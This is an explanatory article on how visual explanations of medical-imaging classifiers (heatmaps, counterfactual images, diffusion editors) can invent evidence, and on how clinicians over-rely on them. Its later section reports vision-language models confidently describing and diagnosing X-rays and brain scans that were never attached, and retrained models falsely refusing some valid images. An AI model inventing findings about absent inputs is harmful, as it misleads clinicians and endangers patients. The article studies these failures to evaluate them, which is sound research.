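# Generated visual explanations that invent evidence, and how decision makers respond to them

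## What a visual explanation is and how it can invent evidence

A visual explanation is a picture that an AI system produces alongside its answer to help a person see what the answer is based on. Such pictures are common in medical imaging, where neural networks score X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin for signs of disease. These networks output a number, and neither their users nor their makers can easily tell why one image scored high and another low. The picture is supposed to explain the score, but it is also made by software and can highlight or draw something that the patient does not have, or something that played no part in the answer.

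### One X-ray, two explanations

The following example is invented, but radiologists have encountered the same problem with a real system. A patient arrives with a pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. Doctors put in a chest tube to drain the air. A chest X-ray then shows the tube and a thin rim of remaining air at the top of the lung. An AI model gives the image a score of 0.85 for pneumothorax, well above its threshold for a positive answer. This model, whose answer needs explaining, is the *classifier*.

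A *heatmap*, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that is supposed to show which parts of the image most influenced the classifier. *Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes these maps as the prevailing kind of explanation in medical imaging. On this X-ray, the red might cover the top of the lung. That gives the doctor a location, but it doesn't show whether the thin edge of the lung, the darkness beyond it or something else in that region raised the score.

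A *counterfactual image* is a copy of the original altered so that the classifier changes its answer. Here it would be an X-ray of almost the same chest that scores negative. If the rim of air has vanished and the lung reaches the chest wall, the doctor will infer that the air raised the score. If the air is still there but the tube has faded, the doctor will infer, more worryingly, that the tube raised it. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, distinguish heatmaps, which mark "where" a change would matter, from counterfactual images, which show "how" the picture would have to look.

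A second model, called a *generator*, usually draws the altered copy. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) used a generator, trained separately from the classifier, that compresses an X-ray and redraws it. The method produces a short looping video in which a feature grows or fades as the classifier's score rises or falls. Two radiologists tried it on real predictions, and one wrote that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax "just because there is a chest tube". The tube is in the image because a doctor has already found the pneumothorax, so a classifier that relies on the tube may do worst on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from it.

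### Faithful, correct and convincing

A doctor can judge an explanation on three separate properties. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what the classifier used, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that their field kept confusing the two. Their paper is about language software, but imaging researchers have borrowed its terms. Kayser and colleagues distinguish both from a third property, *explanation correctness*, which is how far the clinical content of an explanation is true of the patient, whatever the classifier used. They had three radiologists score it from 1 to 7, and they point out that an explanation can be wrong when the AI's answer is right, and vice versa.

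Suppose the classifier in the example did rely on the tube. A heatmap over the rim of air would look convincing and be clinically correct, since there is air there, but it would be unfaithful. A heatmap over the tube would be faithful, but most radiologists would find it odd because a tube is not a disease. A heatmap could also highlight the base of the lung, where there is no air outside the lung but a fold of skin casts a line that resembles a lung edge. This heatmap might look convincing and be wrong about both the patient and the classifier.

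Odd-looking images are sometimes useful. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short account of the same two radiologists' readings, describes a classifier that mistook a port (a small device under the skin through which patients receive drugs) for a mass. The counterfactual image shrank the port, so viewers could tell that the positive answer was not based on a tumour.

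Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about the opposite case, a convincing picture that does not reflect the model. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, calls the medical version an "illusion of interpretability" and warns that it is strongest when a heatmap agrees with clinical intuition.

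A high plausibility rating does not show that a heatmap is accurate, because clinicians cannot tell by looking whether the red area is what moved the classifier's score. In the evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the classifier had got right, so the rating does not cover misclassified images, where a doctor most needs a warning.

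Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it loses some information about what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or type of input.

### Three ways the picture misleads

A *hallucinated feature* is something that an explanation shows or implies without support. The feature may be absent from the original image, or it may have played no part in the classifier's answer.

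In the simplest case, the picture shows a finding that the patient does not have. A generator that redraws the chest in the example might leave a faint round shadow in the other lung, which a doctor could mistake for a nodule. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave an early warning in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that image translation, in which software turns one type of medical image into another, may add or remove signs of disease. They recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly. Three years later, the *Gifsplanation* paper, with the same first author, made use of this ability. It attributes the exaggerated features in counterfactual images to a neural network's capacity to "hallucinate features". A heatmap that shows red over healthy tissue also implies that something is there, although it cannot draw a shadow.

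A picture can also show a real finding that the classifier did not use. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) shows how easily this could happen. The researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers as several published systems had been trained, with every positive X-ray from one collection and every negative from another. Collections differ in small details, such as the style of the marker that labels the left or right side of the body. When the researchers trained generators to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, the generators clouded the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease, but also frequently added or removed markers and annotations.

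To test which of these changes mattered to the classifier, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between images by hand. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Overall, they concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance. A doctor who noticed only the clouded lungs in such a picture would have credited the classifier with an ability to recognize the disease that it mostly lacked.

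The last failure is a heatmap that would look much the same whatever the classifier had learned. It is harder to spot because nothing in the picture has to look wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random numbers, erasing what the networks had learned, and redrew the heatmaps. With one popular method, guided backpropagation, the maps did not change and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. The maps changed with other methods, including plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, the technique behind the *PulmoX-Net* heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example in which someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random before training. If the explanation stays the same, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

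On the example X-ray, an outline-tracing map would pick out the ribs, the border of the heart, the tube and the edge of the lung. The doctor would see the rim of air neatly marked, but the map would mark it just as neatly for an untrained classifier.

Counterfactual images can fail in the same way. Mertes and colleagues trained one generator to turn healthy chest X-rays into pneumonia X-rays and back, using only the two sets of images. They trained another with an added penalty whenever the altered image did not change the classifier's output. The altered images changed the output in 94.68% of cases with the penalty and 37.75% without it. A generator trained without the classifier can still produce polished before-and-after pairs, but they show the difference between the two sets of training images and would be identical if a hospital installed a different classifier.

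### What a counterfactual image can prove

Every counterfactual image contains invented content by design, since it shows a chest or a brain that nobody has. Any error lies in what the reader concludes from the image, not in the invention itself. The image is evidence that the classifier would have answered differently given the altered picture, but not that the patient has the feature that appeared, or that the disease would look like that if the patient developed it.

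*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes the difference unusually easy to see, because it uses no generator and every step can be inspected. The method starts with a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy and finds the most similar scan that it labels a tumour. It identifies the pixels in the second scan that were enough to produce that label. Then it shifts the pixels in a small patch of the first scan towards the second scan's values, a step at a time, and enlarges the patch if necessary, until the classifier's label changes. In the experiments, the patch was placed at the centre of the region that mattered in the second scan.

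One of Kelly and colleagues' examples is a scan with a real tumour that the classifier missed. Their method produces a small change that would have made the classifier answer "tumour". A doctor who took the altered patch for the site of the patient's tumour would be relying on a location that came from a different scan. Kelly and colleagues say explicitly that they are auditing a model, not simulating a disease. They want to expose flaws such as a classifier changing its answer after a small edit with no medical meaning, and the most realistic image is not necessarily the most informative one for this purpose.

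Even a correctly read image supports only limited conclusions, because many different edits can flip the same answer and the method settles on one. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem "under-constrained" and warns that irrelevant changes can slip in, particularly when the classifier's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often it is right. Using a generator adds further doubt because, as Kelly and colleagues put it, one black box is then explaining another. It becomes hard to say whether a change reflects the classifier, what the generator has learned about how diseased scans look, or a by-product of the search. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) similarly objects that although researchers turned to generators to make counterfactual images more plausible, the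 results often fail to match the model's exact decision logic.

### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Whether a misleading picture harms anyone depends on what the doctor does with the AI's answer. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, *underreliance* means rejecting a right one, and *appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

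Suppose doctors read 100 cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them. Each case has only two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer from the AI makes the correct decision.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted, of 80 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, of 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 72 | 75 |

Without an explanation, the doctors accept 60 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, for a total of 72 correct decisions. With an explanation, they accept 66 and reject 9, for a total of 75. Accuracy rises by three points, but overreliance also rises, with the doctors accepting 55% of the wrong answers instead of 40%.

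In this example, the explanation makes doctors agree with the AI more often, by 15 percentage points when it is wrong and 7.5 when it is right, so it has not made them any better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy improves because the AI is right four times out of five. If the same doctors, with the same habits, used an AI that was right half the time, adding the explanation would lower their correct decisions from 67.5 per hundred to about 64. The explanation improves accuracy only when the AI is right in more than two thirds of cases. With the original AI, doctors who accepted every answer without looking at the X-ray would get 80 per hundred right, more than either group.

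This is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, hold that neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI is enough to show appropriate reliance. They discuss a stricter definition, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. To measure this, researchers usually ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's answer. Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish a doctor who had already made the same mistake as the AI from one who abandoned a correct diagnosis to agree with it.

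A real experiment produced a pattern close to the one in the invented example. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from an AI that combines several kinds of input. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single answer and by 3.8 points when it was split by type of input. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against taking the gain as a sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Unlike in the invented example, overreliance did not clearly rise.

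### What each kind of evidence can answer

Computer tests assess faithfulness without doctors by changing the classifier or the image and checking whether the explanation changes accordingly. These tests are indirect, since nobody can observe a network's reasoning and compare the picture with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that tests rely on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models.

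A *reader study*, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under controlled conditions, can show whether an explanation changes their diagnoses or confidence, but it cannot show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decided.

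To find out whether wrong explanations cause wrong decisions, researchers have to vary the correctness of the explanation and the answer separately, as Kayser and colleagues did. Experiments outside medicine can test the same thing with more people, usually lay people. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, and the average study had about 309 participants. Observation in hospitals shows how clinicians use these pictures in ordinary work, but without a comparison group it seldom isolates the cause. Trials of warnings, labels and redesigned screens can show whether a remedy reduces overreliance, provided they also count the right answers that doctors start to reject.

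## How image generators put unsupported features into an explanation

A counterfactual image can reflect the generator's training data as well as the classifier. Latent Shift, the method used to make the looping X-ray videos in the previous section, is simple enough to show where the generator affects the image.

### Latent Shift step by step

Latent Shift uses an autoencoder, a two-part network. The encoder, E, compresses an X-ray x into a list of numbers called a code, z = E(x). The decoder, D, redraws the X-ray from the code. Cohen and colleagues, who published the method in 2021, trained the autoencoder only to redraw X-rays accurately. In their main experiments, the code held 4,608 numbers, less than a tenth of the number of pixels in the image.

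The classifier, f, scores the redrawn X-ray. The method then moves the code in the direction that raises this score fastest:

z(λ) = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

The decoder turns the new code into a new image:

x′(λ) = D(z(λ))

The gradient, ∂f(D(z))/∂z, has one entry for each number in the code, which gives how quickly the score would rise if that number increased slightly. The multiplier λ sets how far the code moves and in which direction. At λ = 0 the code is unchanged, while positive values raise the score and negative values lower it. Decoding the code at a series of λ values gives the frames of the video. Cohen and colleagues searched for a range of λ over which the score fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other. They found that the disease was clearest when the video removed it.

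Moving the pixels directly along the gradient, without the autoencoder, also changes the score, but the viewer sees no difference in the image. A 224-by-224 X-ray has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that changing one pixel by a single grey level moves the score by one hundred-thousandth, and that these small effects add up. Changing every pixel by one level, each in the direction that raises the score, would then raise it by about 0.5, and nobody could tell the two images apart. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

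The decoder prevents this because it has learned to draw chests and not faint speckle. A change to the code appears as a wider heart or a cloudier lung, which a doctor can see. But the decoder can only show the classifier's behaviour in shapes it can draw. If the classifier responds to something else, such as a very fine line at the edge of the lung, the video may show a different change or none.

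The size of the code strongly affects the explanation. When Cohen and colleagues explained predictions of an enlarged heart, a large code produced spotty changes around the heart that did not clearly alter its size. With a smaller code, the whole heart grew and shrank, and with a very small one, the ribs disappeared. They chose a size partly by looking at the results, even though larger codes produced changes that overlapped better with the areas experts had marked. Plausibility therefore influenced the choice of generator before doctors saw any explanations.

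### An explanation of a slightly different X-ray

The video starts from the autoencoder's redrawing of the patient's X-ray, not the X-ray itself, and the classifier can score the two differently. In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues measured this difference by scoring X-rays before and after passing them through the autoencoder without any edit. They used 500 images for each combination of classifier, finding and label.

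Scores fell by an average of 0.12 on images with the finding and by 0.04 on images without it. Images with the finding had started at about 0.56, so redrawing alone lowered their scores by roughly a fifth. One classifier's average score for a mass dropped from 0.61 to 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold for a positive answer. Another classifier's score for fluid around the lungs fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Some scores rose instead. On X-rays of normal-sized hearts, the second classifier's score for an enlarged heart went from 0.29 to 0.36.

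Cohen and colleagues concluded that redrawing seems to remove some of the features that cause high scores. Those features can't appear in the explanation, however important they were to the original score. A doctor watching the video sees only the features that remain after compression and may attribute the whole score to them.

Small findings are the most likely to disappear. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used a similar autoencoder but chose the direction of the edit differently. They took the codes of 250 X-rays with a finding and 250 without it, fitted a boundary between the two groups and moved codes straight across it. This worked fairly well for enlarged hearts. For smaller findings, such as nodules or a partly collapsed area of lung, the edit often changed nothing meaningful. They suspect that the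 autoencoder had lost the necessary detail and that small findings appear in different places in different patients.

Their method has a further weakness as an explanation, since its direction comes from labelled X-rays and not from a diagnostic classifier. The direction also varies with the collection of X-rays used. For partial lung collapse, the averaged directions from two American collections had a similarity of 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Maksudov and colleagues took this as a sign of stability, because random directions scored close to 0. But a similarity of 0.41 still leaves plenty of room for the generator to draw "more collapse" differently depending on the hospital where it was trained.

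### Adversarial networks and the pull of the training set

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks that train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. To make counterfactual images, researchers usually add two penalties. The first increases with the difference between the original image and the same image after it has been translated to the other class and back, which encourages the generator to preserve the patient's anatomy. The second, as in *GANterfactual*, applies when the altered image does not change the classifier's prediction.

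An image generator can add features that the classifier did not use. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia only from cloudiness at the base of the lungs. If a generator draws just that cloudiness, the classifier will label the image as pneumonia. If the generator also adds every other typical sign of pneumonia, the image will get the same label and will probably do better with the discriminator. The additional signs are hallucinated features, supported by neither the patient's X-ray nor the classifier's output.

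Cohen and colleagues based their early warning in 2018 on an experiment that isolated this effect. The models converted one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1), which should leave any tumour where it was. The researchers varied the share of tumour images among the T1 training images from 0% to 100% in eleven steps and trained three kinds of model at each step, 33 in all. They then translated 300 new images, about half of them with tumours, and used a separate classifier with 80% accuracy in place of a doctor.

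The CycleGAN models, which learned from unmatched images, changed the most. As the share of tumours in their target images rose, the classifier labelled a larger share of their translated images as tumours. A model trained with only healthy targets removed tumours, and one trained with only tumour targets added them to healthy brains. CycleGAN training penalises a model when translating an image back does not reproduce the original, but this did not prevent the changes. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network can hide the information it needs to reconstruct the original inside the translated image.

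A second kind of adversarial model, trained on matched pairs, gave steadier labels, but the tumours in its images still grew as the share of training images with tumours rose. Models that minimized the error at each pixel showed the least bias. They failed mainly when their training data contained no tumours, because they had never learned to draw one.

Cohen and colleagues called their most extreme examples a caricature, since few people would train a translation model on tumours alone. But this kind of separation is normal for counterfactual images. Researchers deliberately give the generator one set of healthy images and one set of diseased images, which pushes the generated images towards typical disease as strongly as possible.

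In a 2026 comparison, Kelly and colleagues ran *GANterfactual* with its default settings on brain scans and found that the altered scans resembled each other more than the originals did. They took this as evidence that the generator had learned a single transformation that it applied to everyone. Measured pixel by pixel, every altered scan also differed more from its own original than 99% of pairs of scans in the collection differed from each other. Better settings might have helped, but a doctor can hardly tell which feature mattered from a picture that has changed this much.

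### Diffusion models and features that change together

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To edit an X-ray, the software adds noise to it and then removes the noise in small steps, steering each step towards the desired result. Some methods steer with the gradient of the classifier's score. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) object that this is slow and often brings back the adversarial noise that generators were supposed to prevent.

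Other methods steer with a written instruction, such as "remove the pneumothorax". The editor described by Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, works in 50 steps. At each step, the model estimates the noise once with the instruction (ε₁) and once without it (ε₀), and then exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε₀ + 3(ε₁ − ε₀)

This formula amplifies whatever the model associates with the instruction. In hospital data, chest tubes often appear in X-rays with a pneumothorax and rarely in X-rays without one. A model trained on such data can learn to associate "no pneumothorax" with both a normal lung edge and the absence of a tube, because it has seen few examples of one without the other.

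In one example in *RadEdit* (2023), an earlier editor called LANCE removed a pneumothorax from an X-ray but also removed the chest drain. In another, it kept most of the drain but redrew it to look like a wire, and it failed to remove the pneumothorax. The *RadEdit* method keeps the drain by using masks, which mark the areas the software should change and those it should leave alone.

In the previous section's invented example, a doctor saw the tube fade and inferred that the tube had raised the classifier's score. That inference is sound only if the generator could have removed the air and left the tube. If it always removes them together, the picture would look the same whether the classifier relied on the air, the tube or both. To find out which, someone has to edit the two features separately and score each version.

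Unwanted changes of this sort are fairly common. Afaq and Raza gave several editors the same 2,400 requests to insert or remove findings. *RadEdit* made an unintended change in 7% of cases, and two other recent editors, InstructX2X and PRISM, did so in 8% and 9%. Their own editor did so in 0.8%. It predicts which area the edit should cover and copies every pixel outside that area from the original:

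final image = (1 − A) × original + A × edited version

Here A is the mask, with values from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (use the edited pixel). Afaq and Raza ran the competing methods themselves, which may have favoured their own method. But two readers who did not know which editor had made each image found a similar gap in a sample of 240 requests, with 1.7% for Afaq and Raza's editor and 7.1% for *RadEdit*. Their editor also kept tubes and other devices in 476 of the 480 X-rays that contained them.

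They acknowledge that copying pixels guarantees that nothing changes outside the mask, but not that the mask is in the right place. Their editor also follows an instruction rather than the score of the classifier being explained, so its images become evidence about that classifier only after the classifier has scored them. The editor could still supply the image missing from the question about the tube, an X-ray with the air removed and the tube intact.

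### Tying the edit to the classifier

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 try to reduce the generator's influence over what changes. *Looking in the mirror* presents Mirror-CFE, which does without the separate encoder because the classifier already turns each image into a list of internal features. The classifier also separates any two classes with a flat boundary, which Mirror-CFE treats as a mirror. It moves the image's features straight across the boundary to their reflection on the other side, and a generator draws an image for each point along the way.

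The researchers checked for adversarial noise by blurring the altered images, which should remove faint speckle and restore the classifier's first answer. On handwritten digits, the classifier kept its new answer for 99% of Mirror-CFE's images after blurring, compared with 79% for C3LT, the best of the earlier methods on this test. On blood cells, the only medical images in the main comparison, both methods reached 99%.

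Staying close to the classifier caused visual problems. The first blood-cell image past the boundary changed the classifier's answer, but the researchers judged it to be an adversarial example. The full reflection made the change visible but the image less realistic. Its score on a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, worsened from 86 to 133, compared with 96 for C3LT. Larger images were also blurry at first, because a classifier discards fine detail that isn't needed for classification. The researchers had to restore that detail from the classifier's earlier layers.

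Bender and Morik worked on separating features that change together. In their example, a classifier for blond hair learned from photographs in which blond hair went with heavy makeup, and gradient-based methods tended to change the hair and the eyebrows at once. Their system fits a linear copy of the classifier to the features of a large pretrained image model. It then changes one feature direction at a time until the copy's prediction reverses, and a diffusion model draws each result, so each feature gets its own picture.

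To exclude adversarial noise, Bender and Morik counted an edit only if it also changed the answer of a second network that they had trained to imitate the classifier. On the hair classifier, 42% of their edits passed, compared with 12% to 26.5% for three gradient-based methods. A slower method called SCE reached 92%, but it took about 50 seconds per image, while their method produced about 12 images a second. Their drawings lose some detail and can look too smooth. The edits also follow the linear copy of the classifier, so they can explain the real classifier only as well as the copy matches it. Bender and Morik tested the method on faces and synthetic squares, and nobody yet knows how well it distinguishes air from tubes.

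The most radical option is to use no generator, as Kelly and colleagues did with the patch method described earlier. They counted an edit as successful only if it changed the classification and stayed within a set distance of the original. At a fairly strict limit, the patch method succeeded on 85% of 560 brain scans, more than either *GANterfactual* or a diffusion method. At a similarly chosen limit, it succeeded on 67% of 277 skin photographs, but the generators overtook it once the limit allowed larger changes.

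This design sacrifices some clinical realism, so the altered patch may look like no known disease. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find such patches useful. All three designs were built to show the classifier's behavior more directly, but their images lost something that doctors rely on when they read a scan.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in text, and often explain their answers by citing what the image supposedly shows. They can invent evidence without generating an image, and sometimes without receiving one.

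For *Mirage*, a March 2026 preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them with no image attached to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 returned a structured report on the heart, lungs and blood vessels that ended with "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected". Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a nonexistent brain scan.

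The prompt's wording made a large difference. When it included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described images that had not been provided 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' consumer apps reported the missing image more often, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment removed this advantage.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common single responses, but diseases outnumbered them in total, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. The researchers had told the model that an image was attached, so these figures describe how it responds when misinformed, as might happen when an upload fails.

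Accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. On six standard tests, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy after the researchers removed the images. Some of that accuracy came from lucky guesses, because many of the questions were multiple choice or yes-or-no. But a small text-only model, trained on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat both the leading models and the radiologists' average on new questions from the same test. It must have learned patterns in how people write such questions. Asadi and colleagues claim only that these tests can't show when models use images, not that models never use them.

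Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training penalizes a model for giving the correct answer too low a probability, and the best model that ignores images incurs only slightly more penalty than the best model that uses them:

penalty without images − penalty with images = I(A; V | Q)

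The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. If the question nearly determines the answer, this quantity is close to zero, and training barely favors a model that uses the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn to refuse such inputs.

Later results vary widely between models. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), Gemma 4 was given no X-ray and declined every question about whether a finding was present. Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers without the image, and Mistral Small 4 kept 86%. Mistral did this by answering "no" almost every time, so the bias towards disease that Asadi and colleagues found does not hold for every model and type of question.

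In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested ten openly available models on blank images, unrelated images and wrong images of the right kind. The models answered as though they had the correct image in 45% to 88% of cases. Larger models in one family did this less often, but the largest still did it in 28% of cases. After retraining on examples where the right response was to decline, the ten models did it in 3% to 18% of cases. Human checks suggest that the automated judge overcounted, so the true rates are probably lower before and after retraining.

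The retrained models also refused some valid images. Across four training runs of one model, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% and tended to be higher in the runs that invented less. On average, the four runs almost never answered when given a blank image, but they still accepted a wrong image of the right kind 24% of the time. In a hospital, that would mean describing another patient's X-ray as if it were the current patient's.

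## Computer tests that compare an explanation with its model

Researchers use several computer tests to check explanations without asking doctors, and a misleading explanation can pass any one of them.

### Erasing what the classifier learned

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test in which they randomized a network's layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until nothing learned remained. After each step, they redrew the heatmap and measured how similar it was to the original, for example by ranking the pixels in each map by importance and correlating the ranks. In a second version, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network did no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should have looked different from those of a properly trained one.

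Looking at the maps isn't enough to judge the result. Integrated gradients, a popular method, adds up the classifier's gradients as the image fades in from black. Its map of a bird still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, had almost no relation to the original signs once the top layers were random. A heatmap that shows only the strength of each pixel's influence leaves out these signs.

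Cohen and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer test on a chest X-ray classifier in their paper on Latent Shift. Maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, even when much of the classifier was random. The researchers also made heatmaps from their own videos by marking how far each pixel changed, and these maps lost their resemblance to the original fastest. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* used the shuffled-label test on 148 eye photographs from glaucoma research. For guided backpropagation, the median correlation between maps from networks trained on correct labels and those trained on shuffled labels reached 0.75 in one case, and the researchers dropped the method.

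Failing the randomization test counts against a method, but researchers disagree about how much. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) compared it with an occlusion test, which blurs the areas a map ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients on the occlusion test but worse on the randomization test.

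They had two explanations for the conflict. Randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, nothing above them can use it. A faithful map should therefore leave that patch blank both before and after. The other explanation concerns the way researchers measure similarity. A common measure, SSIM, includes this factor:

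(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of random speckle have a covariance of about zero, so the whole factor is close to zero. A pass shows only that the map changed, so a method that drew nothing but noise would get nearly the best possible result.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to recognize the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test on tasks like these.

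Some maps respond to randomizing one part of a network but not another. In 2026, *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reported that randomizing only the last block of a network changed the network's answer for between a third and two thirds of the images. Maps from a method called LeGrad hardly changed, with correlations above 0.93, though they did change when the whole network was randomized. Other maps in the study passed, but the paper calls a pass "a weak guarantee" because no veterinary specialist had checked whether the maps fell on a lesion.

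A tester can also alter the image instead of the classifier. Zhang, Chao and colleagues did this with a commercial prototype for chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Subtle changes to the X-rays lowered the prototype's AUC by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps. Experts who tried to pick out the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time, so a doctor would have had little warning from either the heatmap or the image.

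### Overlap with expert outlines

Another common test compares the heatmap with an outline that a radiologist has drawn around the disease. The usual score is the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1. Cohen and colleagues kept only the heatmap's strongest pixels, as many as the expert's outline contained, and averaged the scores over 80 images for each finding.

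For enlarged hearts, the overlap scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the classifier and the heatmap method. For pneumothorax, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.03 with all four methods, although the two classifiers had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.67. Choosing pixels at random could score about as well. If an outline covers 4% of the image, a random selection of the same number of pixels has an expected overlap score of about 0.02.

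Either the heatmaps or the classifier could be at fault for the low score. If the classifier relies on the chest tube, a faithful heatmap will mark the tube and miss the air that the radiologist outlined. A heatmap that misses the air is unfaithful only if the classifier relies on the air. The test can't distinguish these cases, because it compares the heatmap with the radiologist's outline and not with the classifier. Cohen and colleagues added that the outlines might be wrong, or that the classifiers might be using another disease that often accompanies a pneumothorax. They wrote that they "cannot conclude which one is in error". They leaned towards the chest tube as the explanation, which one of their radiologists also suspected. They also thought that the X-rays, at 224 by 224 pixels, were probably too coarse to show the fine detail at the edge of the lung.

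A high score is just as hard to interpret. *MedicalPatchNet* describes two hypothetical explanations of a fracture classifier, one highlighting the bones and the other highlighting the markers for the left or right side of the body. A radiologist would find the bones more sensible, even if the classifier had used the markers. The paper also notes that radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a classifier may need only its edges. A faithful map of those edges would score lower because it leaves out the middle.

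*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known medical benchmark. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again to show how closely humans agree. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and tended to be larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM did 56.1% better than the second group.

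The classifier recognized support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the overlap for them was only 0.163. Even the hottest pixel was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. This looks more like a failure of the heatmap than the pneumothorax result does, since it is hard to recognize a device without using its appearance in the image. But a classifier could still rely on signs that usually accompany a device, and Saporta and colleagues also say it is hard to tell whether the model or the heatmap method is to blame. They scored only images in which the classifier had correctly found the condition, so the main results do not cover heatmaps for false alarms.

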